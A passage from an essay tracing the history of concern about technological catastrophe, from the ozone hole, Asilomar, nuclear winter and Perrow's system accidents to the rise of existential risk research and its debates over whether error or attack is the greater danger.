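The ozone layer shields life from ultraviolet radiation. Scientists measure it in Dobson units, 100 of which equal a layer one millimetre thick at surface pressure. Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin (1985), in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*, reported that spring ozone over Antarctica had fallen considerably, with the October figure at the British station at Halley Bay dropping from about 300 units in 1975 to under 200 in 1984. Models had suggested that ozone changes would stay small for at least another decade, but they represented the air at 30° north, and people had treated the results as valid for the whole globe.

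The British team used ground instruments and a record going back to 1957. According to NOAA, the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere, the Japan Meteorological Agency also published early reports of low ozone values, and satellites soon confirmed that the loss covered a large region around the South Pole.

The losses were larger than predicted and occurred at lower altitudes. Chemists had expected chlorine to do most of its damage above 25 kilometres, because lower down it is mostly locked up in two harmless compounds, but the Antarctic ozone was vanishing between 14 and 22 kilometres. Crutzen (2004), in *The Ozone Hole*, explains that this requires five things. In the polar winter, temperatures below about −80 °C produce icy particles. The two harmless compounds react with each other on these particles and release chlorine gas. When the sun returns, it splits the gas into atoms, which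 start a fast chain reaction that destroys ozone. Winds circling the pole hold the air together while more chlorine sinks into it from above.

In this version of the chain, two molecules of chlorine monoxide must react with each other, so the rate of ozone loss rises with the square of their concentration. The stratosphere contains about six times its natural level of chlorine, so Crutzen puts the depletion at 36 times what it was before CFCs.

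Molina and Rowland had come close to spotting the gap. They acknowledged in their paper that they had considered only reactions between gases, and that essentially nothing was known about reactions on particles. The designers of Castle Bravo had likewise left out one reaction that mattered. The chemists at least stated the limits of their knowledge, but nobody could tell at the time that the danger lay in reactions on particles. They were right to raise the alarm, although the mechanism they described turned out to be the less important one over Antarctica.

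### The Montreal Protocol and the world without it

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, while scientists were still settling what caused the ozone hole. The first version only required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the late 1990s, and gave developing countries ten years longer. Atmospheric chlorine would have kept rising under those terms. Amendments agreed in London in 1990 and Copenhagen in 1992 turned the cut into a phase-out. A fund helped poorer countries pay for substitutes, and trade limits made it costly not to join. Every country has now ratified the treaty.

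Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, simulated a world that never regulated ozone-depleting chemicals and let their production grow by 3% a year. Compared with 1980, the simulated world has lost 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. By 2060, the ultraviolet radiation that burns skin has more than doubled in the northern mid-latitude summer. In the preprint, *What would have unregulated CFCs done to the ozone layer?* (Newman, 2008), the global average falls from about 315 Dobson units of ozone in 1974 to 110 in 2065, dropping below 220, the usual threshold for an ozone hole, shortly before 2040.

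The planet would also have warmed more. Lancaster University's *Scientists reveal how landmark CFC ban gave planet fighting chance* describes a later simulation with an extra 2.5 °C of warming by 2100. CFCs are greenhouse gases and account for 1.7 °C of this. The other 0.8 °C arises because plants damaged by ultraviolet light absorb less carbon. The underlying study, *The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink* (2021), gives a range of 0.5 to 1.0 °C for this second figure.

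The assumed growth of 3% is modest, since CFC production had been growing by 12–17% a year before 1974. It is much less modest to assume that nobody would react for 90 years, because people would surely have noticed a hole over the Arctic, or getting sunburnt within minutes, and done something. The simulations are therefore a good guide to what CFCs could do to the planet, but this treaty probably prevented less damage than they show, because without it there would realistically have been a later treaty and a worse hole.

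The ozone layer is recovering slowly. According to the 2022 scientific assessment, as summarised in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, ozone is expected to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica. The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, mainly because of unusual winds, according to ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). The treaty also left a loophole by exempting ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products, on the assumption that only 0.5% would escape and that this use would decline. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports new research estimating that about 3.6% leaks and that use has risen by 163% since 2000. This could delay recovery in the middle latitudes by about seven years.

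### What the ozone case proves

The damage to the ozone layer is very good evidence for the weak claim, that the gravest dangers come from human technology. Competent people made a useful product that seemed harmless, and without building a weapon or making a stupid mistake, they came within a few decades of destroying much of the planet's ozone shield.

The CFC case gives less support to the strong claim that unintended consequences are more dangerous than attack. None of these simulations ends in human extinction, so they show that unregulated CFCs were a global catastrophic risk, but calling them an existential risk would require a further argument about crops and ecosystems. The harm also built up over decades, so people had time to discover it, argue about it and stop causing it, unlike the apprentice in the tale, who needs his master because the water rises faster than he can learn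 to stop it. Mitcham (2021), in *Engineering Existential Risks*, repeats the common remark that chemical engineers both caused the problem and solved it, though he adds that the solution also took political engineering.

How reassuring this is depends on how much of it was luck. The book containing Crutzen's account cites earlier research on supersonic aircraft, the patience of the British observers, and the small number of people living under the hole. Industry chose chlorine for reasons unrelated to ozone, and Crutzen argued in his Nobel lecture that things could have been far worse if it had used bromine instead. By Newman's weighting, a bromine atom is about 60 times as destructive to ozone as a chlorine atom, so the first clear measurements might have revealed a disaster already well under way.

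Many of the first substitutes were strong greenhouse gases, so governments had to amend the treaty again in 2016 to reduce them.

### Asilomar, 1975

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and they had a chance to act before anything went wrong. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He put off the experiment after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and spread. In July 1974 he and other leading researchers published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the riskiest work until they had met to discuss it.

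About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions matched to the estimated danger, ranging from ordinary good practice to sealed laboratories. They recommended postponing the most worrying experiments. They also agreed to use bacteria so weakened that they could not survive outside the laboratory, which made safety less dependent on nobody dropping a flask or forgetting to lock a door. The US National Institutes of Health issued binding rules for the research it funded in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as researchers gained experience.

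No epidemic followed, which could mean that the precautions worked or that there was never any danger. Most biologists came to think they had overestimated the risk, partly because the pause and the rules had let them learn more at little risk. The episode is weak evidence about how dangerous the technology was. It is better evidence that a small profession could stop for a few months when nearly all its members knew one another and little money was yet at stake.

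The organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda because they were worried about accidents and wanted an agreement in four days. At about the same time, the Soviet Union was secretly setting up a large organisation to apply the new genetics to weapons. Using weakened strains in laboratories could not protect against a government that intended to develop dangerous ones.

### Nuclear winter

Paul Crutzen, who had studied the chemistry of ozone since around 1970, also helped to discover an effect of nuclear war that military planners had missed for four decades. In 1982 he and John Birks pointed out that burning cities and forests would put enough smoke into the air to darken much of the northern hemisphere. The following year Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues calculated what this would do to the climate. Soot absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, which lifts the soot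 above the rain that would otherwise wash it out. The ground beneath gets little light and cools. In the worst cases they calculated, temperatures inland fell to between −15 and −25 °C, even in summer.

Their model was simple and left out the oceans, which store heat. Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a better model in 1986 and found a much milder effect, which people called nuclear autumn. Work since 2007 with modern climate models has again found severe cooling that lasts for years, provided that the fires send up as much soot as the modellers assume. The amount of soot is the main point in dispute, because nobody has observed a modern city burning after a nuclear attack. A 2022 study in *Nature Food* estimated that more than five billion people could starve after a war between the United States and Russia. That would still leave many survivors, so extinction would require some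 further disaster.

Under the convention adopted at the start, which classifies a catastrophe by whether the person who began it meant harm, a nuclear winter that follows a deliberately started war counts as an attack. But its mechanism looks much more like that of CFCs than that of a bomb. The generals want to destroy missile bases and factories, and their plan would succeed just as well if the smoke fell straight back to earth. The winter would starve people in countries that had no part in the war, and in the attacker's own.

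Most of the deaths could therefore be unintended even though the war was deliberate. A writer who classifies the war by how it started in one place and by how people died in another can make the strong claim look better or worse at will. Research on side effects can also influence deliberate acts, since a government that believes in nuclear winter has a selfish reason not to strike first.

### Perrow's system accidents

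At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, pumps stopped feeding water to the steam generators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Backup pumps started, but workers had left two valves closed after maintenance, so no water got through. The reactor overheated. A relief valve opened to let out pressure and the reactor then shut itself down, both as designed. The relief valve should have closed again after a few seconds, but it stuck open.

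The operators thought the valve was shut because a control-room light showed that the system had sent the signal to close it. The valve was still open, and cooling water poured out for more than two hours. The operators had no direct gauge of the water in the core and relied on another instrument, which read high because steam was forming where it should not. They had learned in training to fear too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted. The containment building held and little radiation escaped.

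The official inquiry laid much of the blame on the operators. The sociologist Charles Perrow, whom the inquiry had asked for a paper, thought this unfair. Each failure was small and had a backup, but nobody had foreseen the combination, and the operators acted reasonably given what their instruments showed. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow called this a system accident and argued that two properties make such accidents inevitable in the long run.

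**Interactive complexity** means that parts of a system can affect one another in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators cannot easily see. When one station on a car assembly line fails, everybody can see where the trouble is. At Three Mile Island, a leak changed the reading on a gauge meant to measure something else.

**Tight coupling** means that steps follow one another quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack, so a failure spreads before anybody can interrupt it. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so when one department makes a serious mistake, the others can carry on teaching.

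The trouble comes when a system is both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity means people will not understand what is happening, and tight coupling means they will not have time to work it out. Perrow put nuclear plants, chemical plants, missile early-warning systems and recombinant DNA in this group. Adding safety devices, such as the light at Three Mile Island, may not help, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest.

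Perrow also saw a dilemma in managing systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires strict central control, because a wrong move spreads at once. An organisation cannot easily provide both. Perrow concluded that society should abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power, restrict DNA research and shipping, and try to improve most of the other systems he studied.

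Perrow's theory explains Three Mile Island well, but it is hard to test. He gave no way to measure complexity or coupling, and he called accidents inevitable without giving a rate, so his claim is compatible with an accident next year or in a thousand years. He also admitted that true system accidents are rare, and later judged that Bhopal and Chernobyl happened mostly because organisations had not tried very hard to be safe. If so, much of what people fear from dangerous technology can be explained without a theory of system accidents.

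### Organisations that rarely fail

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, asked instead why some organisations run complex, tightly coupled systems every day and hardly ever have a serious accident. From the mid-1980s they studied air traffic controllers, a Californian nuclear plant and the crews of US Navy aircraft carriers, who land jets at short intervals on a moving deck crowded with fuel and explosives.

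The researchers found that carrier crews avoided Perrow's dilemma by changing how they made decisions. In quiet periods they followed rank and written procedure. In busy periods, authority moved to whoever knew most about the problem, and even a very junior sailor could stop a landing. Crews trained constantly, checked one another's work and treated small errors as valuable information. The researchers often tell the story of a seaman who reported that he had lost a tool on the deck, where a jet engine might suck it in. The crew sent the ship's aircraft to land elsewhere until they found the tool, and the next day the seaman's superiors praised him publicly.

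This is evidence against the claim that no organisation can reliably prevent accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems. But the Berkeley group chose organisations with good safety records, so it is hard to tell whether their habits made them safe or whether less fortunate organisations had the same habits. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the record of the US nuclear arsenal. He had expected it to support the optimists, but he found enough close calls to side mostly with Perrow.

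The high-reliability model has a more basic limitation when applied to existential risk, because it relies on organisations failing often on a small scale and learning from it. Naval aviation, for example, became safe after a great many fatal crashes, each of which taught the survivors something. The model may well suit a laboratory or a power station, where minor mishaps are frequent enough to learn from, but it is much less useful where the first serious failure may leave nobody to learn from it.

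### Anders, Winner and Beck

Perrow and the Berkeley group studied particular installations, while other writers made uncontrolled technology a subject of social theory. Three of these writers had quite different ideas about what had gone wrong.

The German philosopher Günther Anders traced the danger to a failure of imagination. In *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* ("The Obsolescence of Human Beings", 1956 and 1980), he argued that people can now make far more than they can picture or feel, a difference he called the Promethean gap. A person can grieve for one death and perhaps imagine ten, but cannot imagine the hundred thousand that a bomb can kill when someone presses a button. Division of labour widens the gap, because each worker does a small, blameless task and never sees the result. On this view, catastrophe does not require hatred, and Anders would have thought it a mistake to attribute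 Hiroshima to malice just because somebody gave the order.

Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, argued in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) that people build large technical systems and then adjust their laws, habits and goals to suit them, until they want what the system can supply. He called this reverse adaptation, and denied that machines literally have a life of their own. For example, an electricity company that has built too many power stations will advertise to increase demand. Winner's reading of *Frankenstein* fits the same idea. He thought Victor Frankenstein's fault was to run away from the creature he had made and take no further responsibility for it. In a 2015 essay for IEET, an institute concerned with emerging technologies, the sociologist Steve Fuller called Winner's book the canonical statement of the runaway-technology theme. Fuller drew from it the lesson that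 people should fear annihilation less than how easily they come to want whatever world seems most likely.

The German sociologist Ulrich Beck published *Risk Society* in 1986, the year of the Chernobyl disaster. Beck argued that industrial society produces dangers as regularly as goods, and that politics was shifting from who gets the goods to who bears the dangers. Many of the new hazards are invisible without scientific instruments, as the ozone hole was, so people depend on experts to identify them. The hazards also cross borders and eventually reach the rich. "Poverty is hierarchic, smog is democratic," he wrote, though poorer people are exposed to more smog. Beck's most useful idea for this debate is organised irresponsibility. So many firms, ministries and consumers contribute to a harm that the law cannot hold any of them responsible, and each can truthfully say that it followed the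 rules.

All three attributed the danger mainly to the normal running of modern society, and little of it to malice. That puts them closer to the strong claim than anyone else before 2000. But none of them compared the probability of an accident with that of an attack, and their arguments don't help in making that comparison.

The researchers who founded the study of existential risk made little use of this work. Hecker (2018), in *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being*, finds that history and political theory have no prominent role in the field, and that its writers believe few others share their concerns. Bostrom wrote in 2009 that recent years had produced three serious books and one major paper on the topic. Hecker replies that philosophers had been arguing about technology and human agency for centuries, and places Anders among the post-war writers who addressed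 closely related questions. Mitcham similarly complains that the field neglects engineering. The word does not appear in the index of Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), one of the field's best-known books.

The neglect is understandable, because the field wanted to rank threats and reduce them, and Anders offers no ranking and few remedies. But it was still a loss. Winner objected to the word "risk" in 1986 because people who use it have already half agreed to weigh the danger against a benefit, while people who call the danger a hazard just want to get rid of it.

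## Existential risk becomes a field of research, 1996 to 2013

### Leslie's catalogue of dangers

Before the 1990s, people who feared for humanity's survival usually studied one danger at a time. Physicists studied the danger from bombs, chemists the loss of ozone, and biologists the escape of bacteria. Isaac Asimov surveyed many dangers together in *A Choice of Catastrophes* (1979), which Beard and Torres call the first non-fiction book on the subject, but he wrote it for the general public.

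The Canadian philosopher John Leslie treated the subject more academically in *The End of the World* (1996). He covered nuclear and biological war, pollution, disease, asteroids, computers, nanotechnology and physics experiments. He also discussed what he called risks from philosophy, such as the doctrine that only reducing suffering matters, which could lead someone to conclude that the world would be better with nobody in it. Leslie guessed that humanity had about a 30% chance of dying out within five centuries.

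Part of his pessimism came from the doomsday argument, which he adopted from the physicist Brandon Carter. Suppose that either 200 billion or 100 trillion people will ever live. About 100 billion have lived so far. If you think of yourself as a random draw from everyone who will ever live, your chance of being roughly the 100-billionth person is 1 in 200 billion in the first case and 1 in 100 trillion in the second. Your position is 500 times as likely with the smaller total, so if you started out thinking the two totals equally probable, you should end up more than 99% sure of the smaller one.

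The arithmetic is right, but the assumption of a random draw is hard to justify. One reply is that a world with 500 times as many people gives you 500 times as many chances to exist, which cancels the effect exactly. Bostrom thought the argument might be sound in theory but that our situation does not meet its conditions. Even if the argument works, it does not identify what would kill everyone, so Leslie still needed his catalogue of dangers.

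### Joy and technologies that copy themselves

The subject reached a much larger audience through Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. He first set out his worries in a short talk to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences in October 1999, later published by the Academy as *technology and humanity reach crossroads*. A longer version, *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), appeared in *Wired* magazine. People compared the article to Einstein's 1939 letter warning President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb, according to *Manifest Technology*, a preview of a lecture Joy gave in Princeton.

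Joy began with unintended consequences. Overuse of antibiotics had bred resistant bacteria, and DDT had bred resistant mosquitoes, because changes to a complex system spread through it in ways that are hard to predict. He had also read a passage in which people hand over one decision after another to machines, because the machines decide better, until society depends on them so completely that turning them off would be suicide. Unlike the apprentice in Goethe's ballad, who doesn't know how to stop the broom, these people would know how to turn the machines off. Joy was dismayed to find that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who had killed three people and badly injured one of Joy's friends.

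Joy thought robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology posed a new kind of danger because their products might copy themselves. A bomb explodes only once, but one tiny robot or engineered microbe could become many. Nuclear weapons also require rare materials and large installations, whereas the new technologies might require little more than knowledge. By this point in the essay, his focus had shifted from mistakes to deliberate harm. He wrote of "accidents and abuses" together, but the power that extreme individuals would gain alarmed him most. He recalled a Frank Herbert novel in which a molecular biologist, maddened by the murder of his family, creates a plague.

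The difference between an accident and an attack is smaller with self-replicating technology than with bombs. A terrorist who sets off a bomb has roughly decided how much damage to do, but one who releases something that multiplies can't stop it any more than someone who released it by accident.

Joy proposed giving up the most dangerous technologies and even the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. He regretted that the Pugwash conferences, at which scientists discuss arms control, had begun about 15 years too late, and he wanted an equivalent for the new technologies before anybody built them. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who studied how organisations take up new technology, replied that Joy had left society out of his forecast. Their example was genetically modified crops, which had also looked unstoppable until the public objected.

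Bostrom doubted that giving up dangerous technologies would work. He argued that an imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy ozone, but that a single breach could be fatal with a machine that copies itself in the wild. He preferred to influence the order in which technologies arrive, so that defences come before the weapons they counter. He wanted superintelligence, meaning a machine far cleverer than any human, to come before advanced nanotechnology, because it could help people defend themselves against nanotechnology, while nanotechnology could not help them defend themselves against superintelligence.

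### Rees on error and terror

Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, published *Our Final Century* in 2003. The American edition's subtitle included "terror" and "error", which became his usual words for deliberate and accidental catastrophe. Rees put the odds that our present civilisation would survive to 2100 at no better than fifty-fifty. People could survive the collapse of civilisation, so this does not mean a 50% chance of extinction. Beard and Torres consider the figure of little scientific value but say it drew attention to the subject.

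Rees bet $1,000 that by 2020 "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event. The bet covered both deliberate attacks and mistakes.

Rees explained why he treated the two together in his foreword to *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). Old technologies, he wrote, limited how bad an accident could be. A steam boiler explosion was horrible for the people nearby but did not harm anyone farther away. (A character in Jules Verne's *Five Weeks in a Balloon* had expected an enormous boiler to blow up the world.) Modern biology might remove that limit, and millions of people would have the necessary skills. He asked whether the global village could cope with its village idiots when even one could be too many.

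Rees attributes both error and terror to technology giving individuals more power. He does not rank them in the foreword. Others later used his distinction to calculate which is more likely to destroy us.

### Bostrom's ranking of 2002

Beard and Torres date the field to Bostrom's 2002 paper because he treated all the dangers as one subject and considered what each would do to humanity's long-term potential. He sorted existential risks into four kinds by outcome. "Bangs" are sudden extinctions. "Crunches" leave people alive but permanently prevent them from developing further. In a "shriek", an advanced civilisation arises but achieves only a narrow part of what was possible, and in a "whimper", it gradually loses whatever made it valuable.

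Only the definition of a bang mentions causes, and it covers both accidents and deliberate destruction. Bostrom listed the bangs roughly in order of how likely he thought each was to cause extinction:

1. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology
2. Nuclear war
3. The shutdown of a computer simulation in which we are living
4. Badly programmed superintelligence
5. A genetically engineered biological agent
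6. Accidental misuse of nanotechnology ("grey goo")
7. Something unforeseen
8. A disaster in a physics experiment
9. Naturally occurring disease
10. An asteroid or comet
11. Runaway global warming

He offered the order as a starting point for discussion and made no firm claims for it.

The nanotechnology he had in mind was a robot the size of a bacterium that feeds on organic matter and copies itself. He thought such a robot would be much easier to develop than a worldwide defence against it, so there would be a dangerous period before the defence was ready. The robots would also be hard to police, because making them would not require rare isotopes or a conspicuous factory. States might be as dangerous as terrorists, since two rivals armed with nanotechnology would each be under pressure to build more weapons and strike first.

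Grey goo ranked lower because careful engineers could prevent such an accident. They could avoid self-replication, make the robots depend on a chemical that does not exist in nature, keep them in sealed containers, or design them so that almost any mutation would stop them working. A malicious designer would leave out these precautions. Bostrom added that military competition might prevent engineers from taking all this care, which would blur the line between accident and intent.

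He blurred it further in his advice to governments. He argued that if a country went ahead with dangerous nanotechnology without adequate controls, other countries should regard the decision as an act of aggression, even if the country had attacked nobody. They might have to use force to stop it.

The superintelligence in fourth place is much closer to the apprentice's broom. Its makers give it a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked the question. The engineered germ in fifth place is mainly the work of a "tyrant, terrorist, or lunatic". But Bostrom also described Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice who accidentally made a mousepox that killed all the unvaccinated mice and half the vaccinated ones. They published the result, which made it available to anyone who wanted to misuse it.

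The strong claim is that unintended consequences are more dangerous than deliberate attack. The ranking shows that Bostrom did not believe this about nanotechnology. It does not settle whether the claim holds for all technologies together, because several accidents lower on the list could add up to a greater risk than the attack at the top. Settling that would require a probability for each entry and a decision about how to classify nuclear war. Bostrom gave only an overall figure, saying that it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25%.

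Beard and Torres complain that Bostrom concentrated on technologies in the paper and neglected the people who might use them, a subject that had interested Leslie. This is only partly fair, because malicious people do appear in the first and fifth entries. But Bostrom says very little about who they would be, how many there are or why they would want to kill everyone.

### How grey goo lost ground

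The American engineer K. Eric Drexler introduced the idea of grey goo in *Engines of Creation* (1986), where he described machines that would build things molecule by molecule, including copies of themselves. In his example, each machine takes 1,000 seconds to make a copy. Starting from one machine, the number would double 36 times in ten hours, to about 69 billion. In less than two days the machines would outweigh the Earth, if they did not run out of materials first. Drexler warned that tough self-copying machines might spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust within days, and that humanity could not risk certain kinds of accidents.

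In 2000, Robert Freitas, another nanotechnology researcher, worked out some physical limits on replicators that consume the living world. Replicators that worked quickly would give off enough waste heat for people to notice them. Those slow enough to add only about 4 °C to global temperatures would need about 20 months to finish, which might leave time to fight back.

Four years later Drexler himself gave grey goo less weight. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), he and Chris Phoenix argued that manufacturers would not need a free-living replicator because they could use a nanofactory, a machine with its tiny tools fixed in place. One nanofactory could make another, so production could still grow very fast, but the tools inside could not escape, live on natural materials or evolve. They argued that building goo would take great effort and bring little reward, while weapons would be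 easier to build and attract more money. They therefore saw the danger mainly as a problem of military competition and arms control.

Both men wanted the technology to go ahead, so they had a reason to play down its most notorious accident. But they warned of an arms race instead of goo, which they would hardly have done only to reassure the public. Their argument also depends on incentives, so it makes sense even if some engineers are careless. The larger uncertainty was whether anyone could build the machines behind the danger at the top of Bostrom's list. The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, argued that they were impossible, and by 2008 they were still hypothetical.

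### Sorting the risks in 2008

Bostrom and Cirkovic brought specialists in many of these dangers together in one book. By their rough bounds, ten thousand deaths would be too few to count as a global catastrophe, while ten million deaths or $10 trillion in damage would be enough. Seth Baum, reviewing the book, counted 25 authors and 22 chapters and wrote that one could see the study of global catastrophic risk emerging as its own field.

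The book opens with an introduction and eight background chapters on topics such as psychological biases and insurance, then sorts the risks into three parts. The chapters on natural risks cover volcanoes, comets and asteroids, and radiation from space. Those on unintended consequences cover climate change, pandemics, artificial intelligence, physics experiments and social collapse. Those on hostile acts cover nuclear war, nuclear terrorism, biotechnology, nanotechnology and totalitarian government.

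Unintended consequences and hostile acts thus get five chapters each. The editors warn that the space given to a risk doesn't measure its danger, and they admit that they often chose categories fairly arbitrarily. For instance, most germs arise in nature, but the editors put pandemics under unintended consequences because trade and travel help germs spread. They put social collapse there too because it could worsen almost any other disaster, including a deliberate one.

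The categories are least clear-cut in the part on hostile acts, which also covers accidents. The chapter on nuclear war includes a war that starts by mistake, and the one on biotechnology includes laboratory accidents. In the nanotechnology chapter, Phoenix and Mike Treder consider it quite likely that somebody would build devastating weapons and then release them by accident, perhaps through an oversensitive automatic system. The editors still placed that chapter under hostile acts, in line with the 2004 paper.

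Loss of control was therefore seen as the main danger of some technologies but not others. The book presents artificial intelligence as dangerous mainly because its makers might fail to give it the right goals, and biotechnology and nanotechnology as dangerous mainly because somebody might obtain them and use them to kill.

### What a conference in Oxford thought

In July 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom had founded at Oxford in 2005, held a conference on global catastrophic risk. It asked participants for the chance that various things would kill a given number of people before 2100. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom published the median answers:

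| Cause of death | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
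| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |

The median for extinction from all causes was 19%.

Nanotechnology is the only technology here with separate rows for weapons and accidents. Participants thought weapons were ten times as likely as an accident to cause extinction, and ten times as likely to kill a billion people. For a million deaths the ratio was five to one, but that comparison is less exact because the weapons row covers all deaths, while the accident row covers only the worst single accident. On nanotechnology, then, participants strongly disagreed with the strong claim.

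The other rows are harder to classify, because an engineered pandemic might begin with a leak or an attack, and a superintelligent AI might kill people because of a programming mistake or because somebody told it to. If we count all the AI deaths as accidents, the unintended risk of extinction is about as large as the risk from nanotechnology weapons. It is smaller than the deliberate risks combined if those include wars and engineered pandemics. These comparisons are rough, since medians do not strictly add up and "all wars" overlaps with nuclear war. The AI row has the same figure for a billion deaths as for extinction, which suggests that participants thought an AI that killed on that scale would probably kill everyone.

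These numbers are the beliefs of one group of people in 2008, and Sandberg and Bostrom advised taking them with a grain of salt. The participants had chosen to attend a conference about catastrophes and were probably more worried than most scientists. Asking people about many separate ways to die also tends to raise their estimates. Sandberg and Bostrom excluded blank answers, although a few may have meant zero. Above all, nobody had any data on deaths from nanotechnology weapons on which to base an estimate.

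### The record of survival

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom argued that most existential risk is anthropogenic, meaning it comes from human activity. He based this on humanity's long record of surviving natural dangers and the lack of any such record for new technologies.

Bostrom had been more hesitant about this argument in 2002, because only survivors can look back on a record of survival. He thought the case for blaming human activity had to rest on studying each danger directly, and he left open whether the survival record added anything.

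In 2005 Nick Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark estimated how often disasters sterilise whole planets. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, because later planets would seldom last long enough to produce any. The Earth formed fairly late, so they concluded that such disasters probably strike a planet less than once in a billion years.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, later did the sum for our own species. If the chance of natural extinction is a constant μ per year, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). Take t as 200,000 years, a cautious age for *Homo sapiens*:

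- At a risk of 1 in 14,000 per year, the chance of lasting this long is about one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower.
- At 1 in 87,000 per year, the chance is about one in ten, so the true risk is probably lower. That is about 0.1% per century.

If we start from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the probable limit falls to 1 in 870,000 per year.

They also tested whether the need for observers could have distorted the result. If extinction were very common and science usually took a very long time to develop, the few species that developed it would be those that did so unusually fast, and they would look back on a short history. Our history is long, so the high risk is still unlikely. In their simplest model, the distortion always raised the limits by less than a factor of two. It becomes serious only if science needs nearly 200,000 years to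 develop, with almost no chance of arriving earlier, which they found implausible.

A low natural risk means that even a small human risk can be the greater of the two, though it does not show that the human risk is high. If the chance of natural extinction is at most 0.1% per century, human activity is the greater danger once its own risk exceeds 0.1%. The participants at Oxford could have overestimated the total risk almost two-hundredfold, and the weak claim that the gravest dangers come from human technology would still be true. Someone who thinks future technology carries practically no risk of extinction would reject even the weak claim, and the fossil evidence cannot disprove that view.

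Snyder-Beattie and colleagues concede that natural and human risks overlap. For example, a germ that evolves in a bat may now spread through air travel, which did not exist for most of those 200,000 years.

### The three waves and the Cambridge centre

Beard and Torres divide the history of the field into three overlapping waves. The first, around Bostrom's early work, grew out of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits. Transhumanists hoped technology would bring much longer lives and far greater intelligence. The same technologies might also kill everyone, so transhumanists needed to find out how to develop them safely. This differed from a fear of technology as such, and Bostrom wrote in 2002 that never developing advanced technology would itself be an existential disaster.

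The second wave came with effective altruism, a movement that began around 2009 and tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. Many of its members concluded that most of the people they could help had not been born yet, so preventing extinction mattered enormously. They chose problems partly by how neglected and solvable they were. According to Beard and Torres, this is one reason the movement put so much effort into AI, even though it did not necessarily consider AI the most likely cause of catastrophe. The third wave, mostly after 2013, pays more attention to weaknesses in society and less to single dramatic causes.

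In the first two waves, the central idea was the loss of humanity's future, and loss of control was one way it could happen. The 2013 paper again classified existential catastrophes by outcome, such as extinction or permanent stagnation, regardless of whether anyone meant to cause them.

The founders of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge made technology more central. In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* (2013), the philosopher Huw Price traces the centre to a taxi ride he shared with Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype. Tallinn thought he was as likely to die in an accident involving AI as from cancer or heart disease, though he later said that this was his view in pessimistic moments. Price was about to take up a professorship at Cambridge, where he already knew Rees, and he introduced Rees to Tallinn. The three announced their plan for a centre in 2012.

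Price defined existential risks roughly as catastrophic risks to the species that are "our fault", because they arise from human technology. This is narrower than Bostrom's definition, which includes asteroids. Price left out natural hazards because they seemed minor by comparison and scientists already understood them better. He also told the University of Cambridge that the danger would be greater if serious researchers avoided such topics because they sounded like science fiction, and that a famous old university could make them respectable. Tallinn compared the work to wearing a seat belt, which is sensible even though most journeys end safely.

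The phrase "our fault" covers both a virus released by a terrorist and one that escapes from a laboratory, and the founders were concerned with both. Rees worried most about biotechnology, and Price borrowed Rees's phrase "by error or by terror" to describe a Cambridge zoologist's fear of designer bacteria. On AI, Price described only accidents. He imagined an automated furniture factory that takes over resources people need to live because that is the best way to make more furniture. He also pointed out that gorillas are dying out because humans have arranged the world to suit themselves, not because humans hate them.

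## The argument that error is a greater danger than attack, 2003 to 2019

Martin Rees paired error with terror without saying which was worse, but the lone attacker was more newsworthy. *The Independent* printed Turney's review, *Our Final Century by Martin Rees* (2003), under the headline "How a bored teenager could destroy the planet". In a 2006 lecture, Rees worried about similar people, those with the mentality of an arsonist or a designer of computer viruses, according to Physics Today's *Is humanity on the eve of destruction?* (2006).

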